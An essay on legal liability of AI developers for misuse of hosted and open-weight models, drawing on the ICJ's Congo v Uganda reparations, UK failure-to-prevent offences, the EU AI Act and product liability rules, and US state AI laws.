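A company with a billion users could afford a duty to review accounts. At ten minutes per account, a million reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for around 100 people. The loss of privacy is a greater concern, because staff would read the conversations of a million harmless people to find 855 dangerous ones. A legislature is better placed than a jury to decide whether finding them justifies that intrusion.

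The quality of the reports depends heavily on the reviewers. They will find it hard to stay alert when they see more than 1,000 harmless accounts for every dangerous one, and many of the harmless accounts will look alarming because the filter picked them out. If the reviewers passed on 1% of the harmless accounts instead of 0.1%, the police would receive about 10,000 mistaken reports, and only 8% of all reports would concern someone planning violence.

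The company could also set its filter to flag fewer people. Suppose the filter then caught only 70% of those planning violence but wrongly flagged just 0.01% of everyone else. With the original reviewers, the police would receive 665 correct reports and about 100 mistaken ones, and staff would read far fewer private conversations. But the company would miss 335 people planning violence instead of 145. No setting avoids both kinds of mistake, so a court should ask whether the company had good reasons for the one it chose.

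Of the 145 people the original system misses, the filter overlooks 100 and the reviewers wrongly clear 45. If one of those 45 later kills someone, the company will look very bad in court because an employee read the conversation and let it pass, even though reviewers who recognise 95% of the dangerous people they see are doing very well. But a low error rate would not answer the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' allegation that someone more senior overruled the investigators.

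OpenAI already follows roughly this sequence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, people review what its automated systems flag, and may dismiss the concern or ban the user, including from other accounts. OpenAI refers some cases to the police, and users can appeal against its decisions. In an earlier statement, quoted by Al-Sibai on the news site Futurism, OpenAI described the reviewers as "a small team trained on our usage policies". A small team could not review a million accounts, so the number of reviewers a company hires will partly determine how many people its filter can usefully flag.

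A company can reasonably lock an account on weaker evidence than it would need to call the police, because being locked out does much less harm to an innocent person than a visit from armed officers.

Developers already report child sexual abuse on a large scale. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to search for it. The law is a good precedent for imposing a duty to report without a duty to search. It is less helpful for judging how accurate reports of violent messages would be, because an abusive image is usually evidence of a crime in itself, whereas assessing a violent message requires predicting what its writer will do.

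### What open release gives up and what it offers

The developer of an open-weight model cannot run any such system for copies on other people's computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested how well two leading open-weight models from China, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, could break into computer networks. It reports that the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. GLM-5.2 performed about four to seven months behind closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months.

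V4-Pro was less capable but much cheaper. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated attack on a company's network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI doesn't assume that open-weight models will keep up, because closed models improved unusually fast in April 2026. But if the gap stays the same, people will be able to do with unmonitored open-weight models what they could do only on a monitored service a few months earlier, and network defenders will have those few months to prepare.

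Open release also has substantial benefits, often for people poorly served by hosted models. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Speakers of a minority language and people who defend computer networks can adapt the model to their needs. A business can build on it knowing the developer cannot later change or discontinue it. Researchers outside the large companies can examine how the model works internally, which they usually cannot do through an API. Ramakrishnan adds that open release may prevent a few large companies from controlling the most capable AI.

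A rule that treated every open release as a breach would ignore these benefits, and would be hardest to justify for models too weak to do much damage. Tse and colleagues sensibly limit their guidance to models near the frontier, so as not to burden people who publish weaker ones.

### Does giving up control end the duty?

One argument compares a stranger who has already downloaded a model to the rebels outside Ituri, whom Uganda did not control and had no duty to restrain. On this view, the developer likewise cannot be in breach for failing to stop the stranger.

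Domestic law offers some support for tying responsibility to control. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that American courts typically do not impose strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control. EU product liability law also takes account of whether a manufacturer still controls its product.

Developers' inability to control a model after release is a convincing reason not to hold them responsible for failing to prevent misuse from then on, but it doesn't excuse the decision to release. A reasonable judge would consider how dangerous the model was and why the developer released it, and would have little reason to object if the model posed little danger.

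In the Congo judgment, Uganda's lack of control over the rebels did not excuse its earlier decision to support them, which broke the ban on intervention. But that breach did not make Uganda responsible for the rebels' looting. For companies, no rule comparable to the ban on intervention forbids publishing a model. To hold the developer responsible, someone harmed by an open-weight model therefore needs a rule that covers both the release and the harm that followed.

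The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility excuse a state when events beyond its control make it impossible to perform a duty, but not when its own conduct caused the situation or when it had accepted the risk. By analogy, a developer that chose to give up control of its model could not use its inability to prevent misuse as an excuse. However, this rule only removes an excuse for breaking a duty, so it does not show that the developer had a duty in the first place.

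Negligence is the most promising source of such a duty. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung imagine a company that releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal then uses it to write malware that causes millions of dollars of damage. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing American law. The criminal's role would not necessarily shield the company, because many courts excuse a defendant for a third party's misuse only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and developers have warned of such misuse. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse.

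There is a good practical reason to examine the release, in keeping with Kooijmans's emphasis on who created the situation. Suppose two companies develop equally dangerous models. One hosts its model, monitors its users and risks a lawsuit whenever it misses something. The other publishes the weights. If losing control ended all responsibility, the second company would risk nothing, and the law would reward it for making itself unable to prevent misuse.

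Hindsight is the main difficulty in judging a release. Ramakrishnan observes that people may discover the most effective ways to use a model, including for harm, only after its release. A court should therefore ask what competent tests would have revealed at the time of release, and ignore abilities that nobody could have found until later. As with hosted models, a developer who knows only that somebody might misuse the model can be required to take only general precautions.

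### What a careful release involves

A developer should test an open-weight model on the assumption that people will remove its safeguards. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI reported that even versions retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability. Testing such versions is much better evidence of diligence than testing whether the published version refuses harmful requests.

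A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who removes the model's safeguards gains less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Leaving material out does not protect against someone who supplies the missing information.

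Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into three zones by risk. A developer would publish the weights of a green model, restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one. The developer would decide based on what people could do with a modified copy and how well society could cope with the results.

The guidance uses Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as its example of a staged release. Z.AI first let selected security partners examine the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access, including through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped to write the guidance, so it is not a neutral judge of its own release. But the sequence makes sense, because a developer can reverse its decision at any stage before it publishes the weights.

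Other developers may find it hard to prove that they were careful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the documentation for open-weight models and found that developers rarely report whether their safeguards resist tampering or whether they have tested this. Some may have run such tests without publishing the results. But if a court adopted the presumption that Judge Tomka favoured for states, a developer with no records of such tests would probably lose.

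A few small responsibilities could continue after release, when the developer has little power left. A developer that discovers a serious flaw can publish a better version and warn people who are at risk, much as Albania should have warned the British ships. It can also ask websites that distribute models to remove dangerous modified copies. Removal makes misuse harder for casual criminals, though determined ones will still find copies elsewhere.

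The question of who should be responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm remains unsettled, and Tse and colleagues deliberately leave it open. A duty of due diligence at the time of release would at least distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Suppose two developers publish similar models, and criminals use both to attack hospitals. The first developer had tested its model without safeguards, found no serious danger and given network defenders three months to prepare. The second had published its model on the day it finished training. A rule that developers have no duty over models they don't control would excuse both, and strict liability would hold both responsible. A due diligence standard would hold only the second responsible.

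A developer that found a serious danger and published the model anyway would be in a much worse position than either. It might argue that a rival's model was already just as dangerous. The victims would then have to show that the attackers could not have used the rival's model instead.

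## Laws that require companies to prevent harm

Unlike a common-law court, a legislature can require a company to prevent harm without first finding a special relationship. It must then decide whose acts the company must prevent, what measures are enough, and whether a company that took those measures has a defence. Britain answered these questions for bribery in 2010 and later for tax evasion and fraud. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws for AI developers, although the two states' laws are more about plans and reports than about prevention.

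### People who act for a company

An organisation commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone acting for it commits a crime and it lacked proper procedures to prevent that crime. HFW's *SFO refreshes compliance programme evaluation standards* lists three such offences in force in Britain, covering bribery, fraud and helping people evade tax.

Under section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, a company commits an offence if a person associated with it bribes someone to win business or some other advantage for it. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company or on its behalf, such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. The company has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribery.

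The fraud offence, in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, took effect on 1 September 2025. It covers only large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of three conditions: a turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The associated person must intend the fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it proves that its procedures were reasonable, or that it was reasonable to have none. Otherwise it faces an unlimited fine.

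The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), explains that prosecutors do not have to convict the fraudster or show that any director knew about the fraud, but they must prove the fraud to the criminal standard. The company then only has to show that its procedures were probably reasonable. This division of the burden resembles the presumption Judge Tomka favoured for states.

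The British offences combine responsibility for the acts of one's own people with a test of the precautions taken, which the International Court of Justice kept separate in the Congo case. Associated persons are like Ugandan soldiers, since they act for the organisation. But a British company with good enough procedures is not guilty of failing to prevent its employee's fraud, whereas precautions were no defence for Uganda when its soldiers looted. The fraud offence is also narrower, because it applies only if the employee meant to benefit the company or its clients, while Uganda was responsible even when a soldier stole gold purely for himself.

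However, an intention to benefit the company is enough even if the person also has other motives. In one of the Home Office's examples, a salesperson misleads customers to earn more commission. This also increases the company's sales, so a court can infer an intention to benefit the company.

### Why customers fall outside these offences

Someone who uses a hosted model to cheat pensioners is not the developer's associated person, because they receive the developer's services rather than perform services for it. They also don't intend the fraud to benefit the developer. The fraud offence would apply if, for example, a developer's sales agent invented safety test results to sell a model to a hospital.

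To extend these offences to customers, Parliament would have to drop the requirement of an intended benefit and define which users and crimes the offences would cover. The present limits make sense because a company chooses, pays and instructs the people who work for it, and usually profits from what they do. A developer earns little from a fraudster's subscription and may not know the fraudster's name.

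However, Britain already requires banks to check their customers for signs of money laundering, even though those customers do not work for the bank. These rules are a better model for AI than the bribery offence in one respect, because they specify which checks a bank must make. If developers could be prosecuted for their customers' frauds, they would need similar guidance on how much checking to do.

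The Home Office's guidance makes the reasonableness of a company's procedures depend on the "level of control, proximity and supervision" the company can exercise over the person. In a chain of subcontractors, a company usually controls only its relationship with the business it deals with directly, so it can ask that business to impose similar conditions on the next. The same test would transfer well to AI developers. The law could expect a great deal of a developer that runs its own chatbot, and less of one whose model reaches users through a reseller.

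Section 199 would be difficult to apply to open-weight models because it concerns the procedures a company had when the associated person committed the fraud. By the time a criminal misuses a downloaded model, the developer can do almost nothing, and could argue that nobody should expect it to have any procedures. An extended offence would therefore have to require courts to examine the precautions the developer took before release.

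### What counts as adequate

Home Office guidance sets out six principles, including commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, training and regular review. Following them does not guarantee a defence, because a company may face unusual risks that the guidance does not mention. But a company that never assessed its risks will rarely be able to show that its procedures were reasonable.

The first jury to consider the adequate-procedures defence rejected it. CMS's *The jury is out on compliance in the first test* describes the prosecution of Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 staff in a single room. Its managing director had arranged bribes in connection with two office contracts worth £6 million. Skansen argued that it was too small to need elaborate controls, that its invoices went through several levels of approval, and that it had a policy on honest dealing,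 which was posted on the office walls. The prosecution replied that nobody at the company was responsible for preventing bribery, that Skansen had not checked whether staff had read its policies, and that it had hardly any records of its efforts to prevent bribery.

CMS, which acted in the case, thinks the prosecution discourages honesty. A new chief executive had discovered the arrangement, stopped the largest payment and reported it to the police. Skansen was by then dormant and had no assets, so the court could not usefully punish it. These are reasonable objections to the decision to prosecute, but they do not help the defence much, because the controls that stopped the last payment came after the earlier bribes.

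In *Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings* (Hilliard, 2026), a judge approved an agreement with a much larger company, the defence and aerospace group Ultra. Ultra would avoid prosecution if it paid a penalty of about £10 million and kept to other terms for three years. The case concerned airport contracts in Oman and Algeria and a government computer security project in Algeria. Employees had discussed paying a "fixer" 800,000 Omani rials, about £1.3 million, to secure the Omani contract. The judge made no findings of fact, but Ultra accepted that it had lacked adequate procedures. It did have a compliance programme, which prosecutors counted slightly in its favour when they assessed how serious the offence was. Ultra lost £31.8 million on the Omani contract and failed to win the Algerian ones, so a company can commit this offence without making money from it.

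These cases are typical. A&O Shearman's *UK SFO new corporate compliance guidance* notes that in every bribery case of this kind that the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) had brought by November 2025, the company had some policies, but people sidestepped them or nobody enforced them. The *SFO Guidance on Evaluating a Corporate Compliance Programme* warns companies against a "paper exercise" and recommends pairing an approval process with audits that check whether people obtain the approvals. The Ugandan government failed to carry out this kind of check after President Museveni ordered his officers to stay out of business. The SFO guidance also accepts that an isolated failure does not prove that a company's procedures were inadequate.

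We know more about which preventive measures fail than about which succeed, because juries give no reasons and Ultra did not contest the point. A trial in June 2027 may clarify the law on bribery. *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims* (Coyle, 2025) reports that prosecutors allege the broker failed to prevent millions of dollars in bribes for reinsurance contracts. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) reports no publicised case under the fraud offence in the offence's first year, which is unsurprising because large fraud investigations take years.

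### A stricter rule for senior managers

Slaughter and May's *Global Investigations Bulletin June 2026* (2026) explains that, under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a company can be liable for any offence that a senior manager commits within the manager's actual or apparent authority. Britain added this rule of attribution in June 2026, and a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had procedures to prevent the offence. The rule covers computer misuse, so if a senior manager at an AI developer ordered an illegal intrusion into a rival's network, the developer could be guilty even if it had trained its staff well.

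Clifford Chance expects prosecutors to find this route easier in many cases, partly because they do not have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company. It is fair to deny a company the procedures defence when the offender is a senior manager, because senior managers run the procedures. Skansen's controls could hardly have restrained its managing director if everyone else was supposed to report to him.

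Britain therefore has a strict rule for crimes by a company's leaders and a rule about precautions for crimes by anyone else who acts for it, but neither rule covers crimes by its customers.

### What the AI laws require

The AI laws do cover some harm by customers and strangers, because they are based on the dangers of a model, not on the developer's relationship with the wrongdoer. They differ in how far they require a developer to reduce those dangers. The last two rows of the table are bills that senators introduced in September 2025. Unless Congress passes them, they will lapse when its present term ends in early January 2027.

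| Law or bill | Must the developer reduce the risk of misuse? | What must it disclose? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for the most serious risks of the most capable models | Serious incidents, to regulators | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Only as far as its own published plan provides | The plan, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | The state's attorney general |
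| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only as far as its own published plan provides | Much the same as in California | The state's attorney general |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | No, but it must put advanced models through a government testing programme | Information about the model, to the government | The federal government |
| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Yes, through reasonable care in design and warnings | Adequate warnings, to users | Injured people and public authorities |

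### The European duty to mitigate

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* comes closest to a duty to prevent misuse. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risks that are specific to the most capable models and could seriously affect health, security or society across the EU. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and protect it against theft. It must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. This duty therefore covers systemic risks from misuse by people who do not work for the developer. The article does not exempt open-weight models.

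This is an obligation of conduct. Under Recital 115 of the preamble, if a model causes a serious incident "despite efforts to identify and prevent" the risks, the developer should keep track of the incident and report it. So failing to report an incident is a breach, but the incident itself is not.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in 2025, a developer identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It must do this at least once before it puts a model on the market, and must decide in advance which safeguards it would need as a model became more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists measures such as filters,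 trained refusals, continuous monitoring and gradual access. A developer that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than earlier industry practice. However, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to justify them, but a company under pressure from competitors can usually find a justification for the limit it wants. The code therefore depends on a regulator willing to reject bad criteria.

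Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Its inquiries into the OpenAI and Anthropic agent incidents will give an early indication of how it uses these powers. Having enough staff may be the harder problem. The code's drafters wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the training threshold. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff.

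Article 55 does not itself give victims a claim for damages. If a developer ignores a serious risk and a criminal exploits it, the Commission can fine the developer, but the victims need another law to recover their losses.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the largest developers of advanced models. Each developer must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. It can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

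SB 53 improves on voluntary promises by making them legally binding. A developer that published a policy of testing every model for help with biological weapons and then skipped the tests could not excuse itself by saying the policy was only public relations. But the state cannot penalise a developer for choosing weak safeguards, as long as the developer describes them honestly and applies them. The law may even encourage developers to write vague plans, since precise commitments are easier to break.

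Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most misuse. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Expert help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed a model through each step of a cyberattack on a hospital, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, even if many patients died.

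New York came closer to a duty to prevent misuse. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Harm caused by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through better design, security or safety procedures.

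That is a fairly complete test of responsibility for misuse, and it lets a careful developer defend itself. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to follow California's law, and the rewrite removed the prohibition. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Both states instead enacted a duty to plan and disclose.

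Disclosure can still help victims. In an ordinary negligence case, claimants can use a developer's published plans and incident reports to show what it knew and what it thought it should do.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has taken a different approach to compensation. Under its new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a developer's breach of Article 55 might help an injured person prove a defect.

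The 1985 rules generally excused a manufacturer if the defect arose after it supplied the product. Under the new Directive, a manufacturer can be liable for later defects that are within the "manufacturer's control". This control covers changes that the manufacturer makes or authorises, and it lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates. Defects within its control can come from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the manufacturer is liable for both. The developer of a hosted model will usually keep this control for as long as it runs the model.

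An open-weight model is harder to classify. The Directive's preamble says a manufacturer should not be liable when an owner fails to install an update it has supplied, which would help a developer that had published a safer version. If a third party removes the safeguards, the developer can argue that the change was outside its control. But the Directive also covers modifications the manufacturer consents to, and many developers publish their models under licences that allow anyone to modify them. A court will have to decide whether such a general permission counts as consent under the Directive.

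The rule on third parties is more favourable to victims. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, although it may be able to recover some of the money from that person. For example, if a hacker exploits a flaw in an AI system that controls a family's heating and starts a fire, the family can claim full compensation from the manufacturer without having to find the hacker.

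This rule helps only after the victim has shown a defect, and a model that a criminal misuses may not have one. The Directive takes account of foreseeable use, including some misuse, but the examples in its preamble, such as a distracted worker or a child, are different from someone planning a murder. The victim's best argument would be that people are entitled to expect safeguards about as strong as those of competing models.

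The Directive also excludes many of the losses that misuse typically causes. It covers injury, including recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a pensioner who sends her savings to a fraudster has no claim under it. Companies cannot claim either, so if criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue, though a patient injured as a result might be able to.

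Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model on a website should therefore be exempt. A company such as Z.AI, which also sells access to its models, will find it harder to argue that publishing them is separate from its business. A manufacturer that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is liable for any defects the model causes in that product.

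The Directive makes some defects easier to prove, but its strict liability has limits. For example, a manufacturer is not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

### A procedures defence or strict liability?

Suppose misuse of a hosted model would cause £8 million of harm a year without monitoring, and that monitoring would cost £2 million and prevent £5 million of the harm. The developer has good reason to install monitoring whether the law makes it strictly liable or gives it a defence of reasonable procedures. But the developer pays for the remaining £3 million of harm under strict liability, while under a procedures defence the victims bear that loss unless they can recover it from the criminals.

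Suppose the developer's engineers know of another safeguard, which would cost £500,000 and prevent a further £1 million of harm. No competitor uses it and no regulator has heard of it. A developer with a procedures defence can leave it out, because a court is unlikely to realise it was available. A strictly liable developer would save money by installing it. This is the best argument for strict liability in a fast-moving field, where companies know much more about possible precautions than courts do.

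Strict liability might also lead a developer to withdraw services that do much more good than harm, because it would have to pay for all the harm while users gain most of the benefit. The developer would have to pay even for crimes that other people chose to commit after it had done everything a reasonable company could to prevent them. That is harder to justify than making it pay for a flaw in its own product.

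Strict liability also deals poorly with the worst disasters. A developer with £1 billion in assets cannot pay for £50 billion of damage, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Rules such as Article 55 are better suited to that problem because they require precautions before anything has happened. Compulsory insurance might help too, if insurers were willing to cover such risks.

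The main danger of a procedures defence is that companies comply only on paper. They may spend their money on whatever looks best in court, such as policies, training certificates and minutes of meetings, and large companies can produce more of these than small ones. The British bribery cases suggest that prosecutors and juries can recognise paper compliance, at least when somebody has paid a bribe. But those cases concern companies that were caught, and weak procedures at other companies may go undetected.

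AI safeguards are easier to measure than the honesty of a company's culture, because testers can attack a model and record how long its safeguards last, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. A court could give more weight to the results of these tests than to the developer's policies. It could also ask how quickly the developer reviewed flagged accounts and whether it fixed the weaknesses that earlier tests had found. A developer could still prepare for the tests it expected, so testers would need to vary them.

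For misuse by customers, a defence of reasonable procedures is the better rule, provided the developer has to prove it and evidence of practice counts for more than documents. The rule should probably be part of civil law, because a criminal fine goes to the state, and the Ultra agreement included no compensation for anyone. Under civil law, careless developers would at least have to compensate victims, although the victims of careful developers would still depend on insurance or a public fund.

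## Proving that prevention would have worked

Even a careless developer does not normally owe compensation for harm that proper care would not have prevented. The claimant has to prove causation, a link between the breach and the injury, and this is harder when the breach is an omission. We know what destroyed a house if a soldier burned it down, but if an officer fails to post a guard and thieves empty the house, we have to predict what they would have done had a guard been there. They might have gone home, bribed the guard or come back the next night.

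The International Court of Justice has placed the burden of proof on different sides in different cases. In the 2007 Bosnian case, Bosnia had to prove that prevention would have worked, and it received no compensation. When the court decided in 2022 what Uganda owed the DRC, it made Uganda prove that its failures had not caused the damage in Ituri.

### From Srebrenica to Ituri

The Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide regardless of whether it could have stopped the Srebrenica massacre, but compensation depended on that question. In paragraph 462 of the Bosnian judgment, the Court required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. Bosnia therefore had to show, with sufficient certainty, that the massacre would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. The judges could not conclude that, so Bosnia received only a declaration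 that Serbia had broken the law.

Requiring proof that prevention would have worked can favour the worst offenders, because when a state does nothing, there is no failed attempt to provide some evidence of what effort could have achieved.

Uganda relied on paragraph 462 when its negotiations with the DRC failed and the case returned to the Court. It noted that the conflict between the Hema and Lendu had begun more than a century before its intervention. It argued that third parties would have done the same damage in Ituri even if Uganda had taken every necessary measure, and that the DRC had to prove otherwise.

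The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in its judgment of 9 February 2022. It held that Uganda owed reparation for all damage resulting from the conflict in Ituri, including damage by third parties, unless Uganda could show that its failures as Occupying Power had not caused a particular injury. The Court distinguished the Bosnian case because its 2007 judgment had interpreted only the Genocide Convention and because Serbia had not occupied Srebrenica. It added that the required causal link may vary with the rule a state has broken and with the nature and extent of the injury.

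The Court said little about why occupation should reverse the burden. It referred to Uganda's duty of vigilance, but Serbia had a duty to prevent too. A better explanation is that an occupier has the power to patrol roads, arrest looters and keep records, so its inaction is more likely to have made a difference, and it is better placed to show what happened. The Court did accept that, in general, it should apply the burden of proof flexibly when the defending state may be better able to establish certain facts. The DRC had also argued that Uganda could hardly demand detailed evidence from Ituri when its own occupation had led to the loss of that evidence.

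Outside Ituri, the DRC had the usual burden of proof. It could claim for damage by rebels only if Uganda's unlawful support for them was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of the injury. The DRC proposed instead that Uganda pay for 45% of all the war damage, because 45% of the country had been under Ugandan influence. The Court found no basis for this in law or in fact.

### The award

| Kind of damage | Claimed by the DRC | Awarded |
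|---|---|---|
| Harm to persons | $4,350 million | $225 million |
| Property | $240 million | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $1,044 million | $60 million |
| The wider economy | $5,714 million | Nothing |
| Total | $11,348 million | $325 million |

The Court rejected the whole of the largest claim, which was for the war's cost to the Congolese economy. Two experts at the University of Kinshasa had estimated that cost with an economic model. Uganda hired the two economists who had developed the model, and they criticised how the experts had used it. The Court held that the link between the invasion and the economic losses had to be direct and certain, and that an unbroken chain of events was not enough.

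For the other claims, the Court awarded "global sums", each covering a whole category of damage. It reserves this method for exceptional cases where a state has clearly caused substantial injury but the evidence does not allow a precise valuation. It did not require the DRC to name every victim or describe every ruined building. It followed the approach of an earlier commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which had accepted weaker evidence but reduced its awards to allow for the uncertainty.

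The reversed burden therefore settled only who had caused the damage in Ituri. The DRC still had to show that the damage existed and roughly how large it was. The Court rejected claims of $97 million for the national electricity company and $69 million for the Congolese army's property, because a government can be expected to document losses by bodies it supervises or commands. Together these made up more than two-thirds of the amount claimed for property, and the Court awarded over half of the rest.

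### How the Court counted the looting

To calculate the sum for natural resources, Nest, a Court-appointed expert, estimated how much gold, timber and other goods the area had produced and multiplied this by a discounted market price. He then estimated what share armed men had taken through theft, fees and "taxes". In Ituri he counted what every armed force and its officials took, but elsewhere only what Ugandan personnel took. His total was $58.9 million, including $41.3 million for Ituri.

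The duty to restrain others made a large difference to the estimate for gold. Nest estimated that Ituri produced about 45% of the area's gold, but it accounted for 77% of the gold value in his total, largely because he counted what all armed groups took there.

Uganda was legally responsible for failing to stop private looters, but this probably added little to the compensation it owed. Nest left out the profits that civilians in Ituri kept, because he assumed that they had mined and traded voluntarily. The International Court of Justice agreed that people who keep their own profits have not looted anything. It recognised that some traders might have robbed others, but it could not tell how often. It therefore relied mainly on Nest's figures for armed men. Someone suing an AI developer over its users could face the same difficulty, since proving that misuse was common does not establish how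 much damage it caused.

### Criticism of the award

Ventura's main complaint in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* is that the Court did not explain how it arrived at the global sums. Readers cannot tell how much of the $225 million was for deaths and how much was for injuries or rape, and a cynic might think the judges "plucked" the figures from thin air.

This criticism is fair for harm to persons. The Court thought Uganda was responsible for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths. The $225 million would come to between $15,000 and $22,500 per death even if it covered nothing else, but it also covers child soldiers, victims of sexual violence, the injured, and displaced people, of whom there were between 100,000 and 500,000 in Ituri alone. The criticism is weaker for natural resources, where the award is close to Nest's published estimate.

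The judges unanimously approved the sum for natural resources. Judge Nawaf Salam voted against the sums for harm to persons and property, as did Yves Daudet, whom the DRC had chosen to sit in the case. Julia Sebutinde, the Court's Ugandan judge, voted for all three sums.

Ventura also thinks the Court loosened its requirements for causation, and expects future claimants to argue for similar treatment. They will have trouble if no one occupied the territory concerned, because the Court relied on occupation to distinguish the Bosnian case.

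### Has Uganda paid?

The Court ordered Uganda to pay $65 million on 1 September each year from 2022 to 2026, with 6% annual interest on late payments. Uganda called the judgment "unfair and wrong" but paid the first instalment on time. According to allAfrica's *Une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée* (2026), the Congolese justice ministry said on 9 September 2026 that Uganda had paid $260 million. That equals four of the five instalments, and the fifth had been due eight days earlier.

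Uganda's payments have not led to prompt compensation for victims. *The scandal of victims' funds in DRC* (2026) describes accusations of massive embezzlement at FRIVAO, the Congolese fund that receives the money. allAfrica's *Constant Mutamba condamné à 10 ans de prison pour détournement* (2026) reports that on 18 September a Congolese court sentenced a former justice minister to ten years in prison for embezzlement connected with the fund.

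The government has since allotted $30 million to each of four provinces, including Ituri, for collective reparations. According to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement alloue 30 millions USD à chacune des quatre provinces concernées* (2026), the fund will release this money only after communities present specific projects. Compensation for individuals must wait for an audit and a final list of victims.

### When a criminal comes between the developer and the victim

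American courts divide causation into two parts, and *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies both to AI. The first is but-for cause, which requires that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The second is proximate cause, which excludes injuries that are too remote or unforeseeable. A later event that relieves the defendant of liability is called a superseding cause.

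But-for cause is often obvious in accidents, such as when a fully autonomous car drives into a barrier. But in a misuse case, the developer can argue that further safeguards would not have stopped the criminal.

A developer can also argue that the criminal's free choice was a superseding cause. But under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, someone's act does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, even if the act is a crime. For example, a hotel that ignores a broken lock on a guest's door cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out. Similarly, a developer that carelessly omitted safeguards against malware could not escape liability just because a criminal chose to write malware.

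Section 449 covers only the kind of harm that made the omission careless. Suppose a developer fails to test whether its model can help with biological weapons, and a user gets the model to write an email that tricks a company into paying a false invoice. Those tests were not meant to prevent false invoices, so section 449 would not help the company. The rule also applies only if the defendant was negligent, so a claimant still has to establish a duty of care.

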